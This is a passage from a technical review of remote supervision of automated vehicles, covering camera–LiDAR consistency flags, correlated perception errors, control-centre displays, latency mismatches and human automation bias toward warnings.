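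The person was still lying in the road, and the flag was missing only because the scene had become familiar. After retraining, the ordinary driving functions, rather than the monitor, have to stop the car for a pedestrian they recognise. Aslam and colleagues do not describe how the car then dealt with the person. The retraining used data from the same scene, so the result does not show that the model can now recognise people lying in other positions or places. An operator cannot take a missing anomaly flag to mean that the way is clear, because a familiar scene can still be dangerous.

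### Errors that both systems share

A common-cause error occurs when one cause makes several perception systems wrong at once, so they may give the same wrong result. A consistency check is weakest against this kind of error because it works only if at least one of the two systems is right or they are wrong in different ways.

Fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and LiDAR by scattering light. Possenti and colleagues note that radar copes much better in such weather, so a perception system that uses radar would be less likely to fail along with the other two. Temperature can also affect several sensors at once. The same review cites studies in which it shifted the calibration of LiDAR and of radar.

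Other causes lie in the software or in shared equipment, as in the model car. Its camera-based and LiDAR-based systems both detected objects with the same small neural network, YOLO Nano. Because this network does not measure distance, the team took the distances from the car's LiDAR camera, a low-power substitute for a full LiDAR sensor. If that device measured 2 metres too far, both lists would be wrong by 2 metres and would still agree. The ID.3 was better in this respect because it ran two different models on data from separate sensors.

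The calculation of the region can also introduce a shared error. On the ID.3, the satellite positioning sensor supplied the data for the car's speed and steering angle, which determine the size and direction of the region. If the speed reading were 18 km/h while the car was driving at 50 km/h, the formula from *Detecting What Matters*, with a minimum distance of 5 metres, would give a region of 15 metres instead of 33. The software would then leave a pedestrian at 25 metres out of both lists, and the flag would be green even if one of the two systems had missed her.

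### How often camera and LiDAR miss the same object

The best available figures come from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran one camera-based and one LiDAR-based detector on the same recorded street scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset in which people have labelled the objects. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they noted whether both detectors, only one or neither had found it.

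The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of objects that both detectors would have missed if the misses were independent. Within 10 metres, for example, the camera-based detector missed 18.7% of objects and the LiDAR-based detector 15.6%, so both would have missed about 2.9% (0.187 × 0.156).

| Distance | Both found it | Only one found it | Neither found it | Neither, if independent |
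|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 70.9% | 23.9% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 34.1% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 34.6% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 22.6% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All distances | 37.8% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

At every distance, the two detectors missed the same objects more often than they would if their misses were independent, and within 10 metres nearly twice as often. This is probably because both sensors sit on the same vehicle, so an object largely hidden behind a parked van is hard for both to detect. Over all distances, 46% of the bicycles were missed by both detectors, compared with 23% of the cars.

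A rough calculation for a consistency flag assumes that each object is alone in the region, that two detections of it always match, and that there are no false detections. The flag is then green if both detectors find the object or if both miss it. Within 10 metres, both detectors would have missed the object in about 7% of green flags (5.2 out of 76.1). Between 10 and 30 metres, the share would be about 30%.

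These percentages do not describe a robotaxi in service, because Cao and colleagues counted objects all around the vehicle, many of them nowhere near its path, and judged each frame separately. A vehicle that tracks objects over time can keep an object in its list after missing it in one frame. Stronger detectors also lowered the share of objects that both missed. However, the analysis did not examine weather or light, which are important causes of failure in both detectors at once, and it counted only misses, not objects that both detectors reported by mistake.

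Older experiments suggest that building two systems separately is not enough to make their errors independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small neural networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs. They measured how strongly the errors coincided with a correlation coefficient *ρ*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both networks always fail on the same images. If each network is wrong with a small probability *p*, then

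P(both wrong) ≈ *ρp* + *p*²

Networks with the same architecture and training data had a correlation of just over 0.7. Training them on separate data lowered it to about 0.6, while changing the architecture made hardly any difference. In another experiment, each network received a view of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a crude imitation of different sensors, and the correlation fell to about 0.25.

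Even a correlation of 0.25 makes a large difference when errors are rare. If two systems each miss a pedestrian in 1% of encounters, both would miss the pedestrian in about 26 of 10,000 encounters, compared with 1 if their misses were independent. The figures from Cao and colleagues for objects within 10 metres imply a correlation of about 0.16, which would give about 17. This assumes that the correlation stays the same for much better detectors, which needs testing before anyone relies on it.

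High confidence scores do not rule out a shared error either. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images by how certain the networks were. The networks' errors coincided almost perfectly on the images with the greatest certainty, while the correlation was between about 0.2 and 0.45 on those with the least. A consistency check would still detect an error if one network called a truck a bus and the other called it a wall, but it would not detect a truck that both networks missed, because their outputs would agree.

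Researchers disagree about how far testing could settle the matter. In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) found that test drives can establish the reliability of a redundant set of sensors if the sensors' errors are only weakly dependent. Gottschalk and colleagues object that, by their calculation, showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

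### How likely is an error after red or green?

The Clausthal papers give no error rates for the flag, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the lists contain a relevant error in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The flag turns red in 80% of checks with an error, and the remaining 20% include the common-cause errors. It also turns red in 1% of checks without an error. A million checks then divide up as follows.

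| | Red | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| No error | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,790 red flags, 800 (about 7%) are due to an error, and the rest are false alarms. Only 1% of checks where there is no error to find give a false alarm, but errors are so rare that these false alarms outnumber them. There is an error in about 1 in 4,900 checks that give a green flag.

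A vehicle that requests an operator's help has stopped because something is unusual, so a perception error is more likely than in ordinary driving. Suppose errors are present in 20% of such cases and the flag works as well as before. Out of 1,000 requests, 200 involve an error and produce 160 red flags and 40 green ones. The other 800 produce 8 red flags and 792 green ones. A red flag now means an error about 95% of the time (160 of 168), and a green flag still leaves about a 5% chance of an error (40 of 832).

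For any other numbers, let *b* be the share of checks with an error, *d* the share of errors detected and *f* the rate of false alarms:

P(error after red) = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

P(error after green) = (1 − *d*)*b* / ((1 − *d*)*b* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*))

In both examples, a red flag multiplies the odds of an error by 80, and a green flag divides them by about 5. A fivefold reduction is reassuring when errors were already very unlikely, but much less so when the vehicle has asked for help, which is when operators most need to know whether the object list is right. The same colour therefore justifies a different degree of trust during remote assistance than during remote monitoring.

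A black flag means that data are missing, so the operator has no comparison with which to update the odds of an error. If the data are missing for a reason unrelated to perception, the chance of an error during a request remains at 20%, four times as high as after a green flag. If the cause is a broken camera, the chance is higher than 20%.

The results for requests depend heavily on the flag working as well in unusual scenes as in ordinary ones. At roadworks, with cones, barriers and odd vehicles, false alarms could be more common. If they rose from 1% to 10%, only 67% of red flags during requests would indicate an error, instead of 95%. If fog or another common cause reduced the share of errors detected from 80% to 50%, the chance of an error after a green flag would rise from about 5% to 11%.

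Repeated checks add less information than independent ones would, because the same error can persist from one check to the next. At ten checks a second, the million checks in the first example take about 28 hours and include an average of about six false red flags a minute. In practice these would come in clusters, because a parked car with a poor width estimate can fail one check after another. False green flags cluster too. If both systems have missed a cyclist behind a van, they will probably miss him again a tenth of a second later, so ten green flags in a row do not count as ten independent confirmations.

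Measured rates can be much worse than these invented ones. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a monitor that watches the internal activity of a LiDAR-based detector for signs of missed objects. In 15.25% of the 6,019 test frames, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the vehicle, or placed one more than 3 metres from its true position. When set to catch 80% of these frames, the monitor also raised an alarm in about half of the frames without such errors.

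With those rates in the formulas, an alarm raises the chance of a miss from about 15% to 22%, and silence lowers it to 7%. These results cannot be applied to the Clausthal flag, because the monitor does not compare two perception systems. A check that uses a second sensor may do better because it has more information. The monitor's detection rate of 80% is the same as in the invented example, but its alarms are far less informative because it raises about 50 times as many false ones per error-free frame. An operator therefore needs to know both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, in the kinds of scene that lead to requests, before assigning a probability to a colour.

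## What do operators see, and what do they need to see?

The Clausthal control centre's screen shows the consistency flag alongside video, laser points, a map, status entries and buttons. An operator has to combine all of these to decide whether a vehicle may drive on, so the flag's value depends partly on what else is on the screen. Control centres differ considerably in what they display, and researchers have tested only a few of the displays with people.

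### The Clausthal screen

Aniculaesei and colleagues built a screen for the parcel delivery van. A list on the left of the screen sums up the vehicle's state in four entries. The group calls the onboard monitoring software "Cage".

| Entry | Possible values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor validity | Valid, invalid | Whether the camera image is sharp enough |
| Mission state | Inactive, active, blocked, completed | How far the van has got with its current trip |
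| Driving mode | Fully autonomous, limited autonomous, remote manual, in-place manual, emergency stop | Who or what is driving |
| Cage state | Safe zone free, focus zone occupied, clear zone occupied | Whether the LiDAR detects an obstacle in or near the braking path |

The middle of the screen shows a drawing of the van from above. A blue rectangle, slightly larger than the real vehicle, marks its outline, and black dots mark the points the LiDAR has measured. The region of interest surrounds the rectangle. The camera images are to the left of the drawing, and the controls, a small map and a list of destinations are to the right. One control centre can supervise several vans, but an operator must take over the control rights for a van before changing its driving mode.

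Two of the four entries, "valid" and "safe zone free", sound broader than they are. They mean only that the picture is sharp and that the LiDAR has found nothing close to the van's path. This version of the software does not compare a camera list with a LiDAR list, so the van's description of the street could still be wrong.

The drawing makes up for some of this, because the dots are measurements rather than finished detections. An operator can see a dense cluster of dots in front of the van and compare it with the video without relying on the software to name the object. Operators do have to learn the colours, though. Green marks the clear zone, the ground the van needs for braking, so black dots on green are a reason to stop. If the screen also showed the group's later consistency flag, green would have two unrelated meanings.

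### Releasing the emergency stop

The van's monitoring software triggers an emergency stop when it detects an obstacle or an unusable camera image, and the operator can also request one from the control panel. Even after the obstacle has gone, the van stays stopped until a person, whom the group calls the safety driver, requests one of the other four driving modes.

The group demonstrated this on a model car that followed an imaginary delivery round. In one scene, children playing ball run into the street and the car stops. The operator watches the video and the LiDAR points until the children have left the road, then switches back to fully autonomous driving. In another, the road narrows and the operator selects the limited mode to get the car through. With the full-size van, the group tried only individual scenes, not the whole round.

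A misread display matters most when the operator releases a stationary van, because the operator is then setting it in motion based on their understanding of the screen. While the van is driving, it brakes on its own data whether or not the operator has understood the screen. While it is standing still, a misunderstanding mostly causes delay.

The operator's settings determine how well the van is protected against a mistaken release. In fully autonomous mode with the cage switched on, the software keeps checking, and the van stops again if the LiDAR detects a child still in front of it. In limited mode, the software checks a smaller area. Aniculaesei and colleagues make the operator and the driving system jointly responsible for driving in this mode because the weaker criteria need careful oversight. The operator can also switch the cage off, which prevents the software from triggering stops.

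With this design, a mistaken release is most dangerous when the LiDAR has missed the obstacle, so no second stop will come, or when the operator has taken a justified stop for a false alarm and therefore weakened the check or switched it off. The group showed that the release works but did not measure how often operators release a van when they should not.

An operator also needs to know why the vehicle stopped, because the cause determines what must change before it can continue. On the Clausthal screen, the operator infers the cause from the entries. "Invalid" points to the camera, and "clear zone occupied" points to an obstacle. Herzberger, Wasser and Flemisch (2022), in *Control Centers for Maneuver-Based Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles*, propose that the vehicle send the cause with its request, together with possible manoeuvres. For example, it might report an obstacle in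 its lane and ask for permission to pass it on the oncoming lane. They did not test the idea on users. It would spare the operator some of the work of inferring the cause, but the vehicle can only report causes that it has recognised. If it has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, it will still report an obstacle.

### Other control centres

A control station used by the car-parts supplier Valeo looks quite different. Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, rebuilt it for experiments. One person supervises four vehicles from a driving seat with a steering wheel and pedals, facing five monitors:

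- A 65-inch monitor at the top shows the position of each vehicle on its own map.
- The left monitor lists the network connection, doors, battery, operating mode and type of every vehicle.
- The middle monitor gives more detail on one selected vehicle, such as its speed, driving mode and indoor temperature.
- The right monitor shows live video from all four vehicles.
- A curved 49-inch monitor on the desk shows the front and rear views for remote driving.

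Kalamkar and colleagues call the readings on the left monitor "sensor data", but these readings concern the vehicle and its connection. They mention neither detected objects nor any indication of how well perception is working. An operator at this station would have to judge the road from the video alone.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center designed a workstation for remote assistance in public transport, with six monitors and a touchscreen. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf and Diermeyer, 2025) reports that it displays video, an overview map, vehicle data, disturbances, a bird's-eye view and the vehicle's planned path. The planned path is useful for a release because it shows which part of the road has to be free. The disturbances are the closest item to a perception status, but they can only include errors that some check has found.

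The robotaxi companies have published only parts of their operators' screens. Wolf and Diermeyer think they are probably holding back the rest for competitive reasons. Motional, Zoox and the former robotaxi company Cruise have shown several video streams next to a simplified drawing of the road and the detected objects. Motional's drawing also includes traffic lights. Waymo said little about its screens in its letter to Senator Markey.

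An operator can compare the video with the drawn objects to find a pedestrian whom both perception systems have missed. But the operator has to notice her in the video and know that the drawing shows every object the planning software uses. A company might leave out minor objects to keep the drawing tidy, and then an object's absence from the drawing would be weak evidence that the software had missed it.

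### What people ask for

The longest list of possible needs comes from Graf's thesis *Far Out* (2024), which includes two studies conducted with Heinrich Hussmann. In the first, 18 IT professionals from the car industry imagined that an automated vehicle needed their help. Before the screen came on, they told the researchers what they expected to see. They drove the vehicle in a simulator with a 180-degree view and then discussed the experience. From their answers, the researchers derived 80 requirements in 12 categories, including tyre pressure and the weather.

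In the second study, ten people worked through the list online. The researchers described a vehicle blocked by an obstacle at a junction, with cars and pedestrians around it. Each participant picked the information they would need, assigned it to a main or a second display, and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Together they chose 20 requirements.

Obstacles ranked first (4.7) in averages calculated from Graf's counts, followed by the all-round view (4.6), the status of sensors other than cameras (4.4) and vehicle speed (4.3). All ten participants wanted obstacles on the main display, but seven put sensor status on the second one. They considered it important but did not want to look at it all the time.

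The original list also had entries for how reliable a sensor's detections are, how many sensors detect an object and which types of sensor they are. These are the closest entries on the list to a consistency flag, and none of them are in the final 20. This is weak evidence against such a flag, because nobody in either study had operated an automated vehicle remotely. People who have not had to decide whether a detection is real may not think to ask which sensors support it.

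In *Effective remote automated vehicle operation*, Gafert, Mirnig and colleagues (2023) combined 36 requirements from Graf and Hussmann's list into 19 display elements and built a full and a reduced version of the display for a headset. Sixteen people without experience of remote operation used them to steer a real miniature vehicle. The study assessed finding one's bearings and driving separately, a sensible distinction for operators who join in the middle of a scene. Since the participants drove remotely, the findings may not apply to remote assistance.

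Wolf and Diermeyer collected 57 display elements from more than 60 existing interfaces and asked nine experts, each with at least a year of experience in remote operation, to rate them. Five experts, chosen at random, considered remote driving, and the other four considered remote assistance. They rated every element at each stage of an intervention as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2). Each cell in the table gives the average rating for remote assistance, followed by the average for remote driving.

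| Element | Vehicle drives itself | Handover to operator | Operator acts | Handover to vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera video | 1.25 / 0.80 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 |
| Vehicle speed | 1.75 / 1.40 | 1.75 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 1.75 / 2.00 |
| Highlighted obstacles | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 1.80 | 1.50 / 1.60 | 0.75 / 1.80 |
| Highlighted road users | 0.00 / 0.40 | 0.25 / 1.40 | 0.75 / 1.20 | 0.25 / 1.40 |
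| LiDAR or other sensor view | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 1.50 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 |
| Overall system status | 1.33 / 1.40 | 1.33 / 1.20 | 1.33 / 1.20 | 1.33 / 1.20 |
| Sensor quality | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 1.20 | 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 1.00 |
| Confidence score | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 1.20 | 0.75 / 0.40 | 0.75 / 1.00 |
| Delay | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 1.40 | 1.50 / 1.60 | 0.75 / 1.40 |
| Network quality | 1.00 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 1.60 | 1.50 / 1.60 | 1.00 / 1.60 |

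All nine experts considered the video necessary from the first handover to the last. While the vehicle drives itself, most other elements could stay off the screen. Highlighted obstacles scored well once the operator was acting, but for the handover back to the vehicle the remote assistance group rated them only 0.75, compared with 1.80 from the remote driving group. Yet an operator who hands back control by releasing an emergency stop needs to know whether the vehicle has detected what is in front of it. The difference between the groups may be due to chance, because they had only four and five members and a single expert can move an average by as much as half a point.

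Wolf and Diermeyer's experts gave sensor quality an average rating of 0.67 for remote assistance, below "nice to have". Graf's participants ranked sensor status third, but they were asked a different question. Wolf and Diermeyer asked only about permanent displays, not temporary warnings, so an expert could reject a permanent display of sensor quality and still want an alert when a sensor fails. Graf's participants also mostly moved sensor status off the main display. The 0.67 average is less reliable than it looks because one of the four experts apparently gave no rating. Three whole-number ratings can produce that average, but four cannot.

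The 57 elements included sensor quality and a confidence score but not agreement between two perception systems, so the experts had no chance to accept or reject a consistency flag.

For the second round, Wolf and Diermeyer built an interface from the elements that the experts had rated at least 1.00 on average for remote assistance while the operator acts. In an online test, 36 people (32 of them men, average age 26) used it to guide a vehicle about 50 metres through a residential street by clicking on photographs of the road. They then rated the elements on the same scale. Highlighted obstacles received 1.53, close to the experts' 1.50. The interface left out sensor quality and the confidence score, so this larger group did not rate them.

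Experts rated delay and network quality higher (1.50 each) than the online participants did (1.00 and 0.92). Graf's ten participants also gave the state of the connection a low rating, with an average of 2.8 out of 5. People who have operated vehicles remotely have probably had to work with a bad connection, whereas the online study used photographs, which could not lag. The online participants also rated vehicle speed (1.97) above the video (1.75), although nobody could navigate by speed alone. Ratings of this kind reflect the task people have just done, which in the online study was clicking through photographs rather than releasing a stopped vehicle.

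### Does it help them?

People can want a display that does not help them, and may not think to ask for one that would. Researchers know that people like the German Aerospace Center's workstation, but not which parts of it are useful. Kettwich and colleagues (2021) showed a clickable mock-up with recorded videos to 13 control-centre professionals. Schrank and colleagues (2024) then simulated requests for help with 34 participants who had the technical qualifications that German law requires of remote operators. Both groups rated usability and acceptance favourably. As Wolf and Diermeyer point out, neither study was designed to find out which elements were necessary for these ratings, or when.

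Their own comparison of two interfaces has a different weakness, because every participant used them in the same order and on the same scene. The first interface displayed everything throughout, and the second showed fewer elements while the vehicle was driving itself. Participants finished 16% faster on average with the second and gave it a usability score of 77 out of 100, compared with 69 for the first, but practice could explain the gain. A third of the participants noticed no difference between the two.

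Kalamkar and colleagues varied the order of the layouts when they compared the Valeo layout with a single 56-inch screen designed for monitoring. People reacted to alerts about a tenth faster on the single screen, and 58% preferred it to both the Valeo layout and a virtual-reality version. The number of alerts people missed did not differ significantly. If missing an alert is more serious than reacting to it a third of a second later, the study did not show that the preferred layout solves the main problem.

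Graf tested whether a display built from the 20 requirements improved situation awareness. The display added highlighted obstacles, LiDAR points, a map and the predicted paths of other road users. Eighteen people watched recorded street scenes in which an obstacle or a road closure had stopped an automated vehicle. They pressed a button when they felt ready to take control, then answered questions about the scene. They answered 51% of the questions correctly with the display and 31% without it, and reported no greater mental effort when using it.

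They also took twice as long, 35 seconds instead of 17. People who looked for longer tended to know more, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra time rather than the display. They still got about half of the questions wrong. In interviews, participants praised the highlighted obstacle, the predicted paths and the LiDAR view, but said the map was too prominent and did not help with the task. Wolf and Diermeyer's experts had given the map 1.75 out of 2 for remote assistance, but a map is more useful for finding a way round a closed road than for seeing what is blocking it.

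In a later experiment, Graf fixed the viewing time at 7 or 10 seconds and tested a display of perception errors. The software assigns a class to each part of the camera image, generates an artificial image from these classes and compares it with the original. Where the two differ strongly, the classes are probably wrong, so the display places a warning symbol at that spot in the video. The fifteen participants saw a simulated junction where unfamiliar roadworks blocked the vehicle's path.

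After 7 seconds, participants answered 40% of the questions correctly with the symbols and 10% without them. After 10 seconds, they answered 80% correctly with the symbols and 38% without. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing how operators read a perception status. The result is encouraging, but each of the four averages comes from only four or five people. Every hazardous area in the scene had a symbol, so the experiment could not show whether people overlook a hazard that the software has failed to mark.

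Graf's result may not hold for the Clausthal flag, because the symbols show where the problem is and the flag does not. His questions also measured what people knew about the scene, which they need to know to decide well, but not the decisions themselves. A direct test would have people release or hold a stopped vehicle, using displays that are sometimes wrong, and count their mistakes.

### When video, boxes and flags fall out of step

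Everything on an operator's screen is slightly out of date, but by different amounts. Video frames are large, so software has to compress them in the vehicle, send them over the network and decompress them in the control centre. An object list takes time to compute but is small and can travel quickly. The system can't set a consistency flag until both lists are available and, if an object in one list has no counterpart in the other, until the timeout has passed.

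None of the studies above measured how much the delays in these data differ, so the numbers in this example are invented. A cyclist crosses in front of a stopped vehicle at 5 m/s. The object boxes on the screen are 0.18 seconds old. The video is 0.3 seconds old over a good connection and 0.8 over a congested one. The camera-based system stops detecting the cyclist while the LiDAR-based system still detects him, and the flag turns red after a half-second timeout.

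| | Good connection | Congested connection |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the video | 0.30 s | 0.80 s |
| Age of the boxes | 0.18 s | 0.18 s |
| Gap between the cyclist and his box | 0.6 m | 3.1 m |
| Scene in the video when the flag turns red | 0.38 s after the mismatch began | 0.12 s before the mismatch began |

With the good connection, the box sits slightly ahead of the cyclist, which few people would mind, but with the congested one it surrounds empty road and the cyclist behind it has no box. To the operator, it looks as if the system has missed the cyclist and detected an object that isn't there, although the LiDAR-based system has located him correctly. The flag also turns red before the video shows what triggered it, so an operator who checks the video immediately sees nothing unusual and may dismiss the warning as a false alarm.

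The example assumes that small messages arrive before the video. If everything waits in the same queue, the boxes and the flag will also be late, so everything on the screen will be older but will match better. The control centre can also match the data by recording time, holding each object list back until the corresponding frame arrives. The boxes then fit the picture, but the faster data is delayed. The vehicle's own motion adds to any mismatch, so even the boxes around parked cars shift.

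Compression causes a different kind of mismatch. It saves data by discarding fine detail, which can blur a distant pedestrian or a thin cable across the road. The on-board perception system works with the original image, so it may list an object that the operator cannot make out. The camera check also runs in the vehicle, so "Sensor validity: valid" can appear beside a blurred picture when the camera is working but the connection is poor. The operator still cannot judge the scene from such a picture.

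If data stop arriving altogether, the last picture and the last flag colour may stay on the screen. In a study by Kalamkar and colleagues, the alerts included frozen video, traffic on the route and a low battery. Participants had to report a frozen picture but ignore one that merely updated slowly. Each alert lasted five seconds. People who only monitored the four vehicles still missed a quarter of the relevant alerts, counting all types, and half of the 16 participants found the camera alerts the hardest to detect. Those vehicles were moving, whereas a frozen picture from a vehicle stopped on a quiet street looks almost the same as a live one.

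The operator's command is also delayed on its way back to the vehicle. Motional's delays are 300 milliseconds to the operator and 80 milliseconds back. If the operator takes one second to look at the picture and press a button, the command reaches the vehicle 1.38 seconds after the camera recorded the scene. A child running at 3 m/s covers about 4 metres in that time. She could be on the pavement in the picture but in front of the vehicle by the time it receives permission to drive, and the vehicle would then have to detect her itself.

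Graf's participants seem to have wanted to see the effect of delay more than a measurement of it. Eight of the ten placed the vehicle's projected position, corrected for delay, on the main display, while eight of the nine who chose the state of the connection put it on the second display. Graf's later display, the Predictive Corridor, shows the vehicle's expected position and the area it would still drive through if the connection failed. This helps someone who is driving remotely, because most of the uncertainty is about where their own vehicle is. Before a release, however, the vehicle is standing still, and the uncertainty is about where the people around it are.

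## How do people misread warnings from automation?

Before releasing a stopped vehicle, a remote operator has to judge where people are now and whether the vehicle has detected them. A consistency flag is not enough to establish either, but operators can read too much into it or learn to ignore it. The table lists seven such misreadings and whether researchers have tested each one with people supervising automated vehicles remotely.

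| Misreading | Example | Tested in remote supervision? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement taken for correctness | Both systems have missed a cyclist, and the operator releases the vehicle on green | No |
| Missing data taken for normality | The flag is black, and the operator carries on as if it were green | Not with flags, but people missed frozen video and other alerts |
| Red taken to mean an obstacle | The systems differ on a parked van's width, and the operator searches for something in the road | No |
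| Red ignored after false alarms | After many needless warnings, the operator dismisses a justified one | No |
| Old flag taken as current | The connection has frozen, and the last green is still on the screen | Not with flags, but people missed frozen video |
| Vehicle-wide flag applied to one object | The operator sees green and assumes that the software has recognised the figure at the kerb | No |
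| Object without a drawn box overlooked | The operator checks the boxed cars and misses an unboxed child | Only with displays that marked every hazard |

No experiment published through 2026 appears to have given remote vehicle operators a wrong consistency flag and counted their mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from students, pilots, soldiers and clinicians, so applying it to control centres is an inference.

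### Trusting green

Automation bias means following an automated signal, or the lack of one, instead of checking other evidence. An operator makes an omission error when they send a vehicle towards a cyclist without looking because the flag is green and no warning has come. They make a commission error when they approve a faulty route because the vehicle proposed it. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, uses the same two terms for people who supervise unmanned ships, and adds that complacent operators take in less of the raw information behind the automated task.

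In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and proposed a single attention-based model for both. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An operator who is also talking to a passenger is therefore more likely to accept a green flag without checking it than one who is dealing only with the stopped vehicle.

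People sometimes abandon a correct decision to follow wrong advice from an automated system. Friedman and colleagues found that clinicians using a computerised diagnostic system did so in 6% of cases. A remote operator who has just joined a scene may have no opinion yet when a warning appears, which could make wrong advice harder to resist.

The more useful a signal is, the more readily people may follow it when it is wrong. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had people search complex scenes for targets using cues in an augmented-reality headset. Arrows and small maps showing the target's location helped more than an icon showing its appearance. But when a cue was wrong, people were most likely to follow it without carefully examining the images if it was the most effective type. Operators may find the Clausthal flag less compelling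 because it gives no location. Graf's warning symbols do give a location, but his experiment did not include symbols in the wrong place.

People can also make too little use of good advice. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present with the help of an automated aid, which gave a judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid would have been right about 93% of the time if it made misses and false alarms equally often. People working with it still performed poorly, and combined its judgement with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. A control centre may therefore have some operators who accept every green flag and others who ignore the flag.

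This variation may also occur in remote supervision. In one experiment, fifteen employees of the truck manufacturer Scania each supervised ten simulated automated trucks driving between two depots. In one event, a bathtub blocked the road, and the truck suggested a route around it and asked for permission to cross the line at the edge of its lane. Participants differed widely in how demanding they found such events. In interviews, some described the strain of having to act without enough information. Others found the work easy because they accepted the system's suggestion without much concern about whether it was right. None of the five events included a wrong suggestion, so the experiment could not show how many people would have approved one.

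### Acting on red, relying on green

Trust in an alarm has two parts, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert appears and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. Meyer had argued in 2004 that compliance should depend only on how often alarms are correct, and reliance only on how often the absence of an alarm is correct. For the consistency flag, these rates are the chance of an error when the flag is red and the chance of no error when it is green.

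Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. Thirty-two students had to track a drifting target with a joystick and, at the same time, press a key whenever a gauge left its permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and it left the range in half of the 80 test trials.

One group of eight students had no aid, and another had a voice alarm that was always right. In the third group the alarm sounded falsely 32 times, and in the fourth it missed 32 of the 40 failures, so both faulty alarms were right in 48 of 80 trials, or 60%. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

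| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid that missed failures | Aid with false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were right | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Silences that were right | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Wrong alarms or silences that people accepted | – | – | 5% | 35% |
| Response time to failures with a true alarm | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 0.41 s | 0.37 s | 1.69 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.61 | 2.04 |

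The first two rows follow from the design. In the last row, a score of 0 would mean people were guessing. If people make both kinds of error equally often, a score of 3.03 corresponds to about 94% correct answers and 2.04 to about 85%.

An aid that gave false alarms made students slower and less accurate than having no aid. They still reacted to 93% of the true alarms, but took about four times as long as those with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues think the students were checking the gauge before responding. Even so, the students reported a failure after about a third of the false alarms.

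This is a mild form of the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop heeding a warning because earlier ones were false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it, *Cry Wolf* (1984). Remote operators risk learning this habit in one task and carrying it into another. In the earlier invented example, about 7% of red flags pointed to an error in ordinary driving, but 95% did during requests for help. An operator who had spent a morning watching moving vehicles would have good reason to ignore red flags, but would be wrong to keep doing so during the next request for help.

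False alarms also affected what the students did while the alarm was silent. In their group, the alarm never missed a failure, and they knew it, so during silence they could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick. But their average tracking error before any alarm or failure was 243, while the groups with a perfect aid or none averaged 131 or less. In an earlier experiment, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where pilots looked while flying a simulated unmanned aircraft (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). Frequent false alarms made the pilots look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

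Checking the video despite a green flag is good practice for an operator about to release a vehicle, but it takes attention away from their other work.

The students whose aid missed failures accepted its silence in only 5% of the cases where it was wrong. They had good reason to watch the gauge, because the aid was wrong in 44% of silent trials. Operators might still miss a wrong green flag, because a flag that is wrongly green once in several thousand checks gives them little reason to keep looking.

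Operators also lack the feedback that the students had, a screen flash after every trial showing whether their answer was correct. In a control centre, a false red flag can become obvious as soon as the operator looks at an empty street, but a false green one may go unnoticed unless something happens. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage partly because they are much easier to notice than misses. If so, operators will learn a lot about the flag's false alarms but almost nothing about the errors it misses.

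Researchers have not settled which kind of error is worse. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms are worse, although the two groups' tracking errors (243 and 182) did not differ significantly. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit traffic warnings, reports that alerts that miss events can be more harmful. The ranking probably depends on the consequences of each error in the task. In a release decision, a missed pedestrian is far worse than a needless look at the video, so an alarm that slows operators down could still be worth having.

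### The 70% figure

In a synthesis of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon found that people tended to do worse with a diagnostic aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people still depend on aids that are less than about 75% reliable. This helps to explain how a poor aid can do harm, since an aid that people ignored would do no harm beyond distracting them.

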